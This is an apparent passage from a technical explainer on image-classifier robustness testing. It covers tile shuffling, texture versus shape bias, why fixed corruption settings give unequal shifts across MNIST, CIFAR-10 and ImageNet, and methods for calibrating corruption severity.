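Some of the loss in accuracy comes from the seams, which add false edges. To check this, Burgert and colleagues copied two-pixel-wide strips along the seams of a shuffled picture onto the intact original. On an 8 × 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 54% with only the strips added and 7% with shuffling, so the seams explain only part of its loss. On a 4 × 4 grid, the modern ResNet-50 scored 87% with the strips and 84% with shuffling, so the seams could explain most of its loss.

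These results bear on a well-known claim that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet prefer texture to shape. The claim is based on a 2019 experiment in which Robert Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. Networks tended to identify the image by its texture, while people tended to go by shape. Burgert and colleagues object that the texture also filled the background and carried bits of outline, and that participants answered by clicking icons that showed silhouettes. In their own test, the basic ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy when they smoothed the texture and nearly three quarters when they shuffled 37-pixel tiles. They conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the shapes of an object's parts.

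However, the shuffle was stronger than the smoothing filter. With nearly the same settings, the filter left the texture score at 0.52, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left the shape score at 0.18. A network that relied equally on texture and shape would probably lose more from the shuffle. A BagNet would also have trouble with the shuffle, because only 2% or 3% of its 33-pixel squares fit inside a 37-pixel tile. The results are consistent with Brendel and Bethge's finding that older networks depend on features a few dozen pixels wide. Those features could be called texture or local shape, depending partly on how the terms are defined.

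The effect of shuffling also depends on the class. For 88% of ImageNet's classes, the basic ResNet-50 lost more accuracy from the 6 × 6 shuffle than from smoothing. Corn, zebra, guacamole, spider's web and stone wall were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape. A picture of a stone wall still shows a stone wall after its tiles are rearranged, so the same shuffle can preserve the correct label for some pictures but not others. Burgert and colleagues found a similar difference between fields. Models for satellite images, where many classes are surfaces such as farmland, lost less from shuffling and more from smoothing than models for everyday photographs.

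### Training on shuffled images

Testing a normally trained model on shuffled images shows what that model relies on, while training a new model on them shows what information a model can still learn from them.

In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50 networks on intact and shuffled pictures to tell which of four image generators had made them. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. They trained a separate network for each alteration, using 12,800 pictures for training and 3,200 for testing, all from the same set of prompts.

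| Training and test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Intact | 100.00% |
| 32-pixel tiles shuffled | 99.43% |
| 16-pixel tiles shuffled | 97.02% |
| 8-pixel tiles shuffled | 92.49% |

When a 224-pixel picture is cut into 784 tiles, each 8 pixels wide, and shuffled, the classifier still identifies the generator more than nine times out of ten. Texture is a likely reason, since a small network given only 38 texture measurements from the full-size pictures reached 99.76% accuracy. Color and brightness may also contribute, because accuracy was still 84.74% on pictures reduced to 2 × 2 pixels.

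The result doesn't show that a network trained on intact pictures would use the same clues, or that it would score 92.49% if someone shuffled its test images. It also doesn't apply to object recognition. Shuffling can make a dog unrecognizable, but it doesn't change which generator made the picture, so the label in this task stays correct however strong the shuffling is. People are poor at noticing these clues. Peng and colleagues' participants were right 62.61% of the time when choosing between two generators with examples in front of them, compared with 50% for guessing.

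A classifier can also be trained on images whose tiles are all rearranged in the same fixed order. This is reversible, so it destroys no information, but it breaks the assumption, built into a convolutional network's filters, that neighboring pixels belong together. In *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?*, a supervised ResNet-18 scored 89.5% when trained and tested on unshuffled CIFAR-10 images, 76.1% when the training and test images had their 8-pixel tiles rearranged in one fixed order, and 65.9% with 4-pixel tiles.

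A small transformer with 4-pixel patches lost no accuracy when the fixed scrambling moved pixels only within 2-pixel tiles. It combines all the pixels of a patch using learned weights, so it can learn the same weights in a different arrangement.

Contrastive training did worse than supervised training on these rearranged pictures, the reverse of the result for finished models. MoCo-v2, another contrastive method, reached 67.2% with the 8-pixel tiles, though its score on ordinary pictures was almost the same as the supervised network's. Much of the problem came from rearranging the pictures before cropping them. Contrastive training relies on random crops, and a crop of an already rearranged picture has its pieces in different places each time. In a separate run, cropping first and rearranging afterwards raised MoCo's accuracy from 65.4% to 77.6%, compared with 82.6% on ordinary pictures.

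Qin and colleagues trained a transformer only on shuffled images and tested it on intact ones. It scored 79.1% on ImageNet, 5 points below the same model with normal training. On ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, cartoons and other artistic versions of ImageNet classes, training on shuffled images lowered accuracy by 17 points, or close to half. The features that survive shuffling are nearly enough to classify ordinary photographs, but they fail much more often on artwork that keeps an animal's shape and omits textures such as fur.

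### Is high accuracy on shuffled images a strength?

A model that recognizes a dog in a heap of tiles might be robust, or it might be indifferent to whether the dog is in one piece. Qin and colleagues treat it as a weakness. They trained transformers to be unsure about shuffled images by adding a second term to the usual loss:

loss = −log P(correct class | image) − λ · (1/K) · Σ log P(class k | shuffled image)

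K is the number of classes, the sum runs over all of them, and λ sets the weight of the new term. The second term is smallest when the model gives every class the same probability.

After this training, accuracy on shuffled images fell almost to chance. Accuracy hardly changed on clean images (79.1% to 79.3%) and rose from 55.2% to 56.2% on ImageNet-C. A benchmark that included shuffling as a corruption would have ranked the new model far below the old one, even though it was slightly better on the other corruptions.

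The gain is small, though, and the model may have learned a shortcut. Seams are easy to detect, so it could have learned to give low-confidence predictions for images with a grid without otherwise changing which features it uses. Another result in the paper is consistent with this. On pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, a transformer with more pretraining classified by texture 57.5% of the time before such training and 56.4% after it. A variant of the loss reduced this to 54.7%.

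Comparing different models gives the opposite impression. In Naseer and colleagues' tests, a small DeiT transformer tolerated shuffling better than convolutional networks did, and its mCE on common corruptions was also much better than ResNet-50's (54.6% against 76.7%). Relying on shape did not guarantee robustness either. When they trained the same kind of transformer on pictures with the natural texture removed, it classified by shape in 93% of cases where shape and texture conflicted, but its mCE was worse than either, at 84.0%. That model was also much less accurate on clean pictures and was trained without augmentation, so its emphasis on shape may not be the only cause of the poor mCE.

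A model that can recognize a dog from its fur after shuffling removes the dog's shape can still hold information about shape. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines whether recent transformers internally separate an object from its background. Simple classifiers trained to read this separation from the models' internal values kept working for most models when random textures replaced the original ones, so in those models the separation can't have depended on texture alone.

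Accuracy on shuffled images is easiest to interpret when compared with people's accuracy on the same images. If most people can still name the object, as with Burgert and colleagues' 36 tiles, a model that fails has missed visible information. Qin and colleagues describe their shuffled pictures as largely unrecognizable, but they didn't test people on them. If people can only guess, a high score shows that the remaining colors and textures predict the label in that dataset, which is evidence more about the dataset than about robustness.

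The model's confidence at those strengths is also worth recording. Low probabilities for every class are reasonable on a fully shuffled photograph, even if the top prediction is wrong. Qin and colleagues show examples in which a transformer predicts the original class of an unrecognizable picture with high confidence, which is a concern even though the prediction is correct.

Strong shuffling also pushes accuracy down toward chance, which differs between datasets. Burgert and colleagues correct for this when they compare datasets:

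share kept = (shuffled accuracy − chance) / (clean accuracy − chance)

The ViT's accuracy on STL-10 falls from 98.9% to 43.7% when 4-pixel tiles are moved, so it keeps 44% of its original accuracy. Chance accuracy is 10% with ten classes, and subtracting it from both figures lowers the share to 38% (33.7 / 88.9). On ImageNet, where chance is 0.1%, this correction would make almost no difference.

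## Why does the same setting produce a different shift on another dataset?

AugLy's blur and brightness functions don't adjust their settings to the size or content of the picture, so the same settings can leave one dataset nearly intact and badly damage another. The table shows how one fixed group of settings affects the three standard datasets.

| Setting | MNIST, 28 pixels wide | CIFAR-10, 32 pixels wide | ImageNet crop, 224 pixels wide |
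|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, factor 2 | Black and white pixels stay the same | Every value above 127 becomes 255 | Every value above 127 becomes 255 |
| Blur, radius 2: share of the image width | 7.1% | 6.3% | 0.9% |
| Blur, radius 2: contrast left in a pattern that repeats four times across the image | 20% | 29% | 98% |
| Pixelation, ratio 0.25: blocks left | 49 | 64 | 3,136 |
| Shuffling, factor 0.2: pixels that change value | About 6% | Nearly 20% | Nearly 20% |

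For a given setting, the size of the shift depends on an image's dimensions and pixel values, and how far accuracy falls under a shift of that size depends on the task.

### Image size

A blur radius of 2 pixels is 1/16 of the width of a CIFAR-10 image. The same proportion is a radius of 14 pixels for a 224-pixel-wide ImageNet crop and 1.75 pixels for a 28-pixel-wide MNIST image.

The pen strokes in MNIST are only about 3 pixels wide, so a blur radius of 2 affects the whole stroke. The center of a long white stroke drops from 255 to about 140. If two strokes are separated by a 4-pixel black gap, as in the loop of an 8, the middle of the gap rises from 0 to about 78. The difference between ink and background then shrinks from 255 levels to about 60. In an ImageNet crop, the same blur softens only the edges of a dog's leg that is 25 pixels wide and leaves the middle unchanged.

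Pixelation takes a ratio, so a given setting keeps the same share of the pixels in any image, but the number of blocks left to show the object depends on the image's original size. At a ratio of 0.25, the ImageNet crop still has three times as many blocks as an unaltered CIFAR-10 image has pixels. The same setting reduces a CIFAR-10 image to 64 blocks, and reducing the ImageNet crop to 64 blocks takes a ratio of 0.036.

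The effect of image size on shuffling depends on the scale of the features a classifier uses. With a factor of 0.2, there is a 13% chance that all nine pixels under a 3 × 3 filter are in place, whatever the image size. Shuffling damages larger features less in a large image, because a classifier can average over more pixels. Shrinking a shuffled ImageNet crop to 32 × 32 averages 49 pixels into each new one, which reduces the random speckle to about a seventh. A CIFAR-10 image is already that size when it is shuffled, so it has no extra pixels to average. Of the four operations, only brightness doesn't depend on image size.

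The size of the object is what matters, and the width of the image is only a substitute for it. A CIFAR-10 frog usually fills the frame, while a pedestrian in a street scene may take up a small fraction of it. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for programs that count people in crowds, therefore ties blur and loss of resolution to the typical distance between heads in each picture, so the setting in pixels varies between images.

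### Pixel values

Doubling the brightness leaves black at 0 and white at 255. MNIST digits consist mostly of black and white pixels, so the only visible change is that the gray pixels along the edges of the strokes get lighter, which makes the digit look slightly bolder. In a photograph whose values are spread evenly from 0 to 255, doubling sets about half of them to 255 and raises the average by 64 levels. A classifier that stays accurate at this setting on MNIST has therefore barely been tested for robustness to brightness changes.

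Darkening, unlike brightening, does change the digits. A factor of 0.5 halves the white strokes to about 127 and leaves the background black, so a digit loses half its contrast, just as a photograph does. A digit classifier could therefore appear unaffected by brightening but sensitive to darkening only because of where the dataset's pixel values lie.

The shift also depends on the brightness formula. ImageNet-C adds a constant, which changes black pixels. Adding 0.3 of the full scale to an MNIST digit raises the background by about 77 levels while the strokes stay at 255, so the contrast falls by 30%. This changes most of the image's pixels, whereas AugLy's brightness function hardly alters the image.

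For shuffling, what counts is how often two randomly chosen pixels have different values. If 80% of the pixels are black and 20% are white, a pixel that receives a random replacement changes with probability

2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

If pₖ is the share of pixels with value k, the probability that a shuffled pixel changes value is 1 − Σ pₖ². With 256 equally common gray levels, this is 99.6%. In a color photograph, a pixel stays the same only if its red, green and blue values all match those of the pixel that replaces it. A factor of 0.2 selects 157 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit, but only about 50 of them change. To change 20% of the digit's pixels, the tester would have to raise the factor to about 0.63.

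However, the pixels that do change in MNIST change by the full 255 levels, and those in a photograph usually change by much less. For two random pixels, the average squared difference is twice the variance of the image. The black-and-white digit has a standard deviation of 102 levels, and a photograph might have one of 60. With a factor of 0.2, the root-mean-square change over the whole image is then:

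- MNIST: √(0.2 × 2 × 102²) ≈ 65 levels
- Photograph: √(0.2 × 2 × 60²) ≈ 38 levels

The photograph's shift is three times as large as the digit's when measured by the number of altered pixels, but the digit's is 1.7 times as large as the photograph's when measured by the size of the alteration. Neither figure necessarily predicts the loss of accuracy. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, point out that impulse noise alters only a few pixels but does drastic damage, while fog and brightness alter the whole image but leave its local structure intact.

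### The task

Even on the same altered images, a classifier can lose much more accuracy if it has to distinguish classes by fine detail. Suppose a bird in an ImageNet crop has barred feathers whose pattern repeats every 8 pixels. A blur with a radius of 2 leaves the bars with 29% of their contrast and hardly affects the bird's outline. A classifier can still use the outline to label the image "bird", but the bars may have been the only feature that distinguished the species from a similar one. CIFAR-10 has broad classes such as ship and frog, while ImageNet classes are often individual species or breeds.

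A tester can isolate this effect by scoring one ImageNet classifier twice on the same blurred pictures, first on whether it chose the exact class and then on whether it labeled each bird as any kind of bird. The pixels and the model are identical, so only the task can explain the difference between the two drops in accuracy. Matching the blur strength across two datasets won't remove this cause, and perhaps it shouldn't, because sensitivity to lost detail is part of what makes a task fragile.

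Differences in chance accuracy and clean accuracy also make shifts hard to compare across datasets. Suppose blur lowers a CIFAR-10 classifier from 95% to 75% and an ImageNet classifier from 76% to 56%, a loss of 20 points each. The CIFAR-10 classifier looks more fragile if we compare errors, because it makes five times as many as before and the ImageNet classifier only 1.8 times as many. But the ImageNet classifier looks slightly more fragile if we compare accuracy above chance, because it keeps 74% of it and the CIFAR-10 classifier keeps 76%.

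*Robustness Analysis on Foundational Segmentation Models* (Schiappa, Azad and colleagues, 2023) reports the same reversal. It tested models that outline every object, applying 17 alterations at five levels to two datasets, COCO and ADE20K. Mask2Former with a ResNet-50 lost an average of about 14 points on COCO and 11 on ADE20K. Because its original score was much lower on ADE20K, it kept only 57% of its performance there, compared with 68% on COCO.

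### Enlarging small pictures

When testers enlarge CIFAR-10 pictures for an ImageNet network, the effect of pixelation and shuffling, like that of blur, depends on whether they corrupt the pictures before or after enlarging them. The table shows what the network receives in each case for pictures enlarged from 32 to 224 pixels.

| Operation | Applied before enlarging | Applied after enlarging |
|---|---|---|
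| Blur, radius 2 | Equivalent to a radius of 14 | A radius of 2 |
| Pixelation, ratio 0.25 | 8 × 8 blocks, each 28 pixels wide | 56 × 56 blocks, each 4 pixels wide |
| Shuffling, factor 0.2 | About 205 misplaced squares, each 7 pixels wide | About 10,000 misplaced single pixels |
| Brightness, factor 2 | Nearly the same either way | Nearly the same either way |

Pixelation after enlarging removes almost nothing, because the original picture was only 32 pixels across and the pixelated one is still 56 blocks across. Shuffling after enlarging scatters specks that each cover 1/49 of an original pixel, while shuffling before enlarging produces blotches of the wrong color that are large enough to hide an eye or a wheel. Smooth enlargement softens the edges of these blotches and blocks but leaves their size about the same.

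Pixelation can have almost no effect on a large photograph if the program resizes the image afterwards. Shrinking a photograph by a factor of 4 and enlarging it again leaves 256 distinct pixels along a side that had 1,024. If the program then resizes that side to 256 pixels, the model receives almost the same detail as it would have from the original. The same setting leaves a 256-pixel picture with only 64 distinct pixels along a side. *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2021) avoids this difference by first resizing every image so that its shorter side is 256 pixels. Two of its four datasets contain higher-resolution pictures of varying shape, so without that step the shift would also have varied between pictures in the same dataset.

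Even ImageNet-C has had confusion over the order of cropping and resizing. The release notes for the copy distributed with TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, list a correction to that order, so scores from before the correction aren't strictly from the same test as later ones.

### Equal severity levels, unequal settings

Many testers hope to avoid the problem by comparing datasets at the same severity level. But Hendrycks and Dietterich made separate versions of their benchmark for different image sizes, and the level numbers stand for different settings in each. YAMLE's copy of the code has one set of values for images up to 32 pixels wide and another for images above 64 pixels, which evidently correspond to CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C:

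| Level | Gaussian blur, CIFAR-10-C | Gaussian blur, ImageNet-C | Pixelation ratio, CIFAR-10-C | Pixelation ratio, ImageNet-C | Brightness constant, CIFAR-10-C | Brightness constant, ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 3 | 0.85 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

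The smaller values for CIFAR-10-C are sensible, since a blur of 6 pixels would cover almost a fifth of the picture's width. But the levels still aren't equal. As a share of image width, the CIFAR-10-C blur is 2.8 times as heavy as the ImageNet-C blur at level 1 and 1.2 times as heavy at level 5. From level 1 to level 5, the radius grows by a factor of 2.5 on CIFAR-10-C and 6 on ImageNet-C. If accuracy falls more steeply from level to level on ImageNet-C, the steeper rise in blur may fully explain it.

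For pixelation, which dataset has the harsher shift depends on whether the tester measures the percentage of pixels left or the number. The strongest setting on CIFAR-10-C leaves 20 × 20 blocks, or 39% of the original number of pixels, while the mildest on ImageNet-C leaves 36%. Every ImageNet-C level is therefore harsher than every CIFAR-10-C level by percentage. But the strongest ImageNet-C setting still leaves 3,136 blocks, about three times the 1,024 pixels in an unaltered CIFAR-10 image.

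The brightness values are the most surprising, because brightness doesn't depend on image size. Level 4 on CIFAR-10-C adds the same constant as level 2 on ImageNet-C, and level 5 adds the same as level 3. The contrast corruption is also milder on CIFAR-10-C at every level. A CIFAR-10 classifier that loses less accuracy than an ImageNet classifier at brightness level 5 was tested on a weaker change.

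Some operations barely work on very small images. For defocus blur, CIFAR-10-C uses a disk with a radius of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 pixels at the first three levels. A disk that small contains only its central pixel, so all the blur at these levels comes from a slight smoothing step meant to soften the disk's edge. At level 5, the CIFAR-10-C disk has a radius of 1.5 pixels and is a square of nine pixels, while the ImageNet-C disk has a radius of 10 and contains 317. The two radii are nearly the same share of the image width (4.7% and 4.5%), so defocus blur at level 5 is one case where the levels of the two datasets roughly match.

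Papers still use the severity level as if it were the same unit on every dataset. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), which studies models that adapt to test images as they arrive, uses level 5 on ImageNet-C to match its CIFAR-10-C tests. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) uses levels 1, 3 and 5, with settings from CIFAR-10-C for some images and from MNIST-C for others. Both choices are fine for comparing methods on one dataset.

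### Code for other image sizes

Software that accepts images of any size doesn't necessarily adjust the corruption strength to match. YAMLE chooses from fixed lists of settings based on image width. It has a separate list for images exactly 64 pixels wide, and no Gaussian blur list for images 33 to 63 pixels wide. At level 5, a 64-pixel image gets a Gaussian blur of 1.5 pixels, or 2.3% of its width, while a 65-pixel image gets 6 pixels, or 9.2%. Pixelation at the same level leaves 1,024 blocks in the 64-pixel image and 256 in the 65-pixel one. All larger images use the same list as the 65-pixel one, so a photograph 1,024 pixels wide also gets a blur of 6 pixels, only 0.6% of its width. Elastic transformation is an exception because its settings are multiples of the image width.

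Michaelis and colleagues adapted the ImageNet-C corruptions for object detection, in which a model draws a box around each object, and released them as a package called *imagecorruptions*. Its PyPI page describes the functions as generalized to any dimensions and aspect ratio and to grayscale images, but doesn't mention rescaling the strengths. If a Gaussian blur stays at 6 pixels, it covers 1.2% of the width of a 500-pixel photograph, typical of the PASCAL VOC dataset, and 0.3% of the width of a 2,048-pixel street scene from Cityscapes. A tester who uses the package on several datasets should read the code for each corruption before comparing the results.

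The ImageNet-C functions in an older PyPI package accept only color images of 224 × 224 pixels, so a CIFAR-10 picture has to be enlarged first. This works reasonably well for blur. The strongest Gaussian blur then has a radius of 6/7, or 0.86, of an original pixel, close to the value of 1 in CIFAR-10-C. But the pixelation test becomes nearly useless. The strongest setting leaves 56 blocks across, compared with 20 in CIFAR-10-C, and removes almost nothing because the original picture was only 32 pixels wide.

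### Which conclusions survive

Suppose three classifiers are equally sensitive to blur, and each loses one point of accuracy for every 1% of the image width in the blur radius. With AugLy's default radius of 2, the MNIST classifier loses about 7 points, the CIFAR-10 classifier 6 and the ImageNet classifier 1. A tester who compared these losses would conclude that digit recognition is the most fragile task, even though the three classifiers are equally sensitive.

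Comparisons of operations across datasets fail for the same reason. If blur lowers accuracy more than brightness does on MNIST but less on a set of photographs, the classifiers may still have the same weaknesses, because the settings blurred the MNIST images heavily and barely brightened them. Averages over several datasets are also unreliable, since the dataset with the largest shift can dominate the result.

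Differences in corruption strength also complicate claims that robustness transfers from one dataset to another. *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks* (Yamada, 2022) reports that models trained for robustness on ImageNet don't retain it after full retraining on CIFAR-10. Comparing a model's advantage on ImageNet-C with its advantage on CIFAR-10-C would mix the effect of retraining with the effect of different corruption strengths. Comparing the retrained model with an ordinary one on the same CIFAR-10-C files avoids this, although a corruption that is too mild could still hide a real advantage.

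Although the same setting can produce a different shift on another dataset, testers can still rank models within one dataset, compare training methods on the same files, and show that a model does worse as the strength of one operation increases. But a ranking holds only for the strengths tested. If model A scores 90% under light blur and 50% under heavy blur, and model B scores 87% and 60%, which model ranks higher depends on the blur radius the tester chooses.

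The ranking of models can also change from one dataset to another. In Schiappa and colleagues' results for labeling every pixel, the larger Mask2Former keeps 92% of its performance on COCO, while ODISE, a model built on an image generator, keeps 88%. On ADE20K, ODISE keeps 89% and Mask2Former keeps 87%. The reversal could come from the different pictures, from unmatched corruption strengths, or from training, since Mask2Former was trained on ADE20K and ODISE was not.

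A comparison across datasets can still be informative when the same setting should be milder on the dataset that does worse. Michaelis and colleagues tested the detector Faster R-CNN on COCO and Cityscapes, and its clean scores were almost equal, at about 36 on the same scale. The corruptions reduced its score to 18.2 on COCO and 12.2 on Cityscapes. Cityscapes images are much wider, so a blur of fixed radius covers a smaller share of their width and can't explain the larger loss on that basis. Michaelis and colleagues note that Cityscapes contains many small objects, which a few pixels of blur can erase regardless of image width.

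## How can strengths be chosen so that shifts are comparable?

Two shifts can look equally strong to a person, change the pixel values by the same amount, or reduce a reference model's accuracy by the same proportion. Settings that match two shifts on one of these measures usually don't match them on the others, so a tester has to choose a measure before choosing settings such as a blur radius or brightness factor. AugLy's intensity values don't help, because the library calculates them from the settings alone.

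### By eye

The simplest method is to raise the strength until a picture is clearly altered but still readable. Papakipos and Bitton chose the strengths for their AugLy test this way. Cavusoglu, Eryuksel and Altinuc (2021), in *Increasing Data Diversity with Iterative Sampling to Improve Performance*, did the same for a competition in which every team had to use the same network and could change only the data. They altered small, gray, MNIST-style pictures of the Roman numerals i to x with AugLy's pixel shuffling, pixelization, blur and other functions, and adjusted the settings by trial and error so that the numerals stayed recognizable. They used the altered pictures for training, but someone building a test suite has to make the same judgment.

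Looking at the pictures can reveal that a shift has changed the correct label, which a formula for pixel differences would miss. Cavusoglu and colleagues give the example of mirroring, which turns the Roman numeral "iv" into "vi". A heavy blur could similarly merge the strokes of "viii" until it reads as "vii".

However, readability only sets an upper limit on strength, so two settings can both leave a picture readable even though one barely changes it. The judgment also depends on how large the picture appears on the screen. A blur with a radius of 2 pixels is obvious in an MNIST digit enlarged to the size of a photograph, but the same blur is almost invisible in an ImageNet crop shown at that size. At its actual pixel size, the digit is less than a centimeter wide on an ordinary monitor, and its blur is much harder to see. Testers with different screens could therefore reasonably stop at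 different strengths.

### By image similarity

Image-similarity measures replace the tester's eye with a calculation. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between corresponding pixels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher value means the altered image is closer to the original. At 40 dB a typical pixel is off by about 2.5 gray levels, and at 20 dB by about 25.

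SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the two pictures one small window at a time. Let μ and μ′ be the average pixel values in the original and altered windows, σ² and σ′² their variances, and c their covariance, which is high when the same positions are bright in both:

SSIM = [(2μμ′ + 6.5) / (μ² + μ′² + 6.5)] · [(2c + 58.5) / (σ² + σ′² + 58.5)]

The first factor compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. The constants prevent division by zero. The score for the picture is the average over all windows, and identical pictures score 1.

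For the 16-pixel example used earlier, with the whole image as a single window, the scores are:

| Operation | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, factor 1.5 | 14.1 dB | 0.89 |
| Blur, radius about 0.7 | 19.6 dB | 0.91 |
| Pixelation, ratio 0.5 | 20.1 dB | 0.93 |
| Shuffling, factor 0.25 | 13.4 dB | 0.70 |

Brightening is almost as severe as shuffling by PSNR, even though it is mostly reversible, but about as mild as blur by SSIM. Pixelation gets the best score on both measures even though it erases the checkered pattern. SSIM also depends on the window size. The SSIM for pixelation is 0.05 in a window that covers only the checkered corner.

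To match two datasets, a tester alters a sample from each, measures the average similarity to the originals and adjusts the settings until the averages agree. Pixel shuffling doesn't need this search, because its expected MSE can be calculated from the shuffle factor and the variance of the image. The digit and the photograph compared earlier reach 20 dB at shuffle factors of 0.03 and 0.09, respectively. A match may be impossible for brightening, because no factor above 1 can bring a purely black-and-white digit down to 20 dB.

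In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, the most detailed recent example, Kexin Zhang and colleagues added six corruptions that imitate faulty sensors to four from Hendrycks and Dietterich's files. The six are random dead pixels, salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels), scattered blots, one large mask, missing rows and columns, and a regular grid of dead pixels, which they call structured dropout. These six had no published severity levels, so the team measured similarity to the originals, using PSNR and SSIM, on 500 pictures per dataset, drawn evenly from the classes. They wanted similarity to fall at every step, from a PSNR of about 25 dB and a high SSIM at level 1 to 12–14 dB and an SSIM of 0.30–0.40 at level 5.

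The PSNR values are close to these targets. At level 5 on ImageNet, the six corruptions measure between 11.4 and 12.8 dB, but their SSIM ranges from 0.14 for salt-and-pepper noise to 0.67 for the large mask. Each corruption has only one setting per level, so it generally can't meet two targets at once. Zhang and colleagues write that they calibrated the levels before evaluating any model. They also wanted accuracy to stay above chance at level 5, which similarity scores alone can't guarantee.

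Their measurements are also strong evidence against using PSNR and SSIM to match different operations. The table shows two groups of ImageNet conditions with nearly equal scores on both measures. The accuracies are for one of the study's three models, which classifies 70% of the clean images correctly.

| Alteration | PSNR | SSIM | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, level 5 | 24.7 dB | 0.71 | 24% |
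| Motion blur, level 1 | 23.7 dB | 0.73 | 57% |
| Structured dropout, level 1 | 24.3 dB | 0.72 | 63% |
| Motion blur, level 5 | 18.0 dB | 0.47 | 14% |
| Random dead pixels, level 3 | 17.8 dB | 0.49 | 35% |
| Structured dropout, level 3 | 18.3 dB | 0.49 | 55% |

JPEG compression at level 5 and structured dropout at level 1 are almost the same size of shift by either measure, but accuracy differs by 39 points. Another model in the study shows a similar gap, scoring 34% and 69% on the same two conditions. Structured dropout at level 1 blacks out one pixel in 64 and leaves the rest unchanged, so nearly all the detail remains. Strong JPEG compression makes small errors almost everywhere and removes fine detail throughout the picture. Squaring and averaging the errors can give the same result for a few large errors as for many small ones.

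The measures are more useful for comparing a single operation across two datasets, where they show how unequal the standard severity levels are without running a classifier. Gaussian noise at level 5 has a PSNR of 13.4 dB on ImageNet and 20.3 dB on CIFAR-10, which means typical pixel errors of about 55 and 25 on the 0–255 scale. For fog at level 1, the values are 14.4 and 26.2 dB. The six new corruptions differ by less than 1 dB between the datasets at level 5, because their settings are fractions of the pixels, lines or area, which suit any image size. Motion blur on CIFAR-10 has the same PSNR, SSIM and accuracy at levels 3 and 4, so one of those levels is wasted.

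Matching the PSNR can even reverse a conclusion. Under level 5 noise, the model keeps 7% of its above-chance accuracy on ImageNet and 35% on CIFAR-10, so noise seems far more harmful on ImageNet. But level 2 on ImageNet and level 4 on CIFAR-10 have nearly the same PSNR (21.4 and 21.2 dB), and there the model keeps 64% on ImageNet and only 42% on CIFAR-10. The strongest CIFAR-10 noise also does more harm than the mildest ImageNet noise, despite having a better SSIM (0.67 against 0.58). Part of the reason may be that the CLIP encoder in these models works on 224-pixel images, so each noisy CIFAR-10 pixel becomes a blotch about 7 pixels wide.

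Some image-quality scores don't need the original picture, which would be convenient for photographs from real use. *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness* (Drenkow and Unberath, 2025) compared four such scores with the accuracy of three networks under the 75 conditions of ImageNet-C. The rank correlations were between 0.01 and 0.43, where 1 would mean that quality and accuracy ranked the conditions identically. For single pictures, the scores were barely better than chance at predicting whether a network would be right. These results pool 15 types of corruption, so a score could still correlate with accuracy within one type, such as blur.

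### By a baseline model's accuracy

Instead of measuring the pictures, a tester can measure the damage to a baseline model and set the strengths so that this damage is equal on every dataset. The target should allow for chance. If the baseline is to keep half of its above-chance accuracy, then:

target = chance + ½ · (clean accuracy − chance)

A CIFAR-10 baseline with 95% clean accuracy has a target accuracy of 10 + ½ · 85 = 52.5%. An ImageNet baseline with 76% clean accuracy has a target of 0.1 + ½ · 75.9, or about 38%.

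The tester then searches for the settings. Suppose the CIFAR-10 baseline scores 60% at a blur radius of 1.0 and 45% at 1.2. A radius of 1.1 should bring it close to 52.5%. If the ImageNet baseline scores 46% at a radius of 3 and 30% at 4, its setting is about 3.5. A few thousand pictures are enough for this search. With 5,000, the sampling error of 0.7 points corresponds to a radius error of about 0.01 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 0.04 for ImageNet.

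Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) used this approach on a large scale in *RDumb* to test methods that keep adjusting a model as unlabeled test images arrive. When the difficulty of the images changes abruptly, a fall in accuracy could come from the adjustment method or from a harder corruption. They therefore built a benchmark, Continuously Changing Corruptions, in which the corruption changes gradually while the difficulty stays nearly constant.

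Press and colleagues' benchmark applies two ImageNet-C corruptions to each picture, one after the other. They interpolated the original settings to get severities from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25, which makes 21 strengths for each corruption. With 15 corruptions, there are 210 ordered pairs and 441 combinations of strengths for each pair. They tested a ResNet-50 on 5,000 pictures for every combination, about 463 million altered pictures in all. To move from one corruption to the next, they weaken one or strengthen the other in small steps, always choosing the step that keeps the ResNet-50's accuracy closest to a target. The targets are 34% for the easy version, 17% for the medium one and 2% for the hard one.

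The ResNet-50 scores 17.3% on the finished medium version, almost exactly as planned, but accuracy across nine networks ranges from 12.2% to 47.8%, and a vision transformer scores 42.0%. A strength that is very severe for the baseline can therefore be moderate for another model. Still, Press and colleagues report that the accuracy of vision transformers also stays stable as the corruptions change, so the calibration is useful beyond the network that produced it.

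*RDumb++* (2026) uses the medium version to compare adaptation methods, all applied to a ResNet-50. Calibrating and testing with the same kind of network is not a problem here, because every method starts from the same model and runs on the same stream.

The method is circular when used to compare datasets. In the invented example, the baseline keeps half of its above-chance accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet because the tester chose blur strengths that produce this result. If the ImageNet baseline were twice as sensitive to blur, the tester would give it a lighter blur and the two results would again be equal. Equal results are therefore not evidence that the baseline is equally robust on both datasets.

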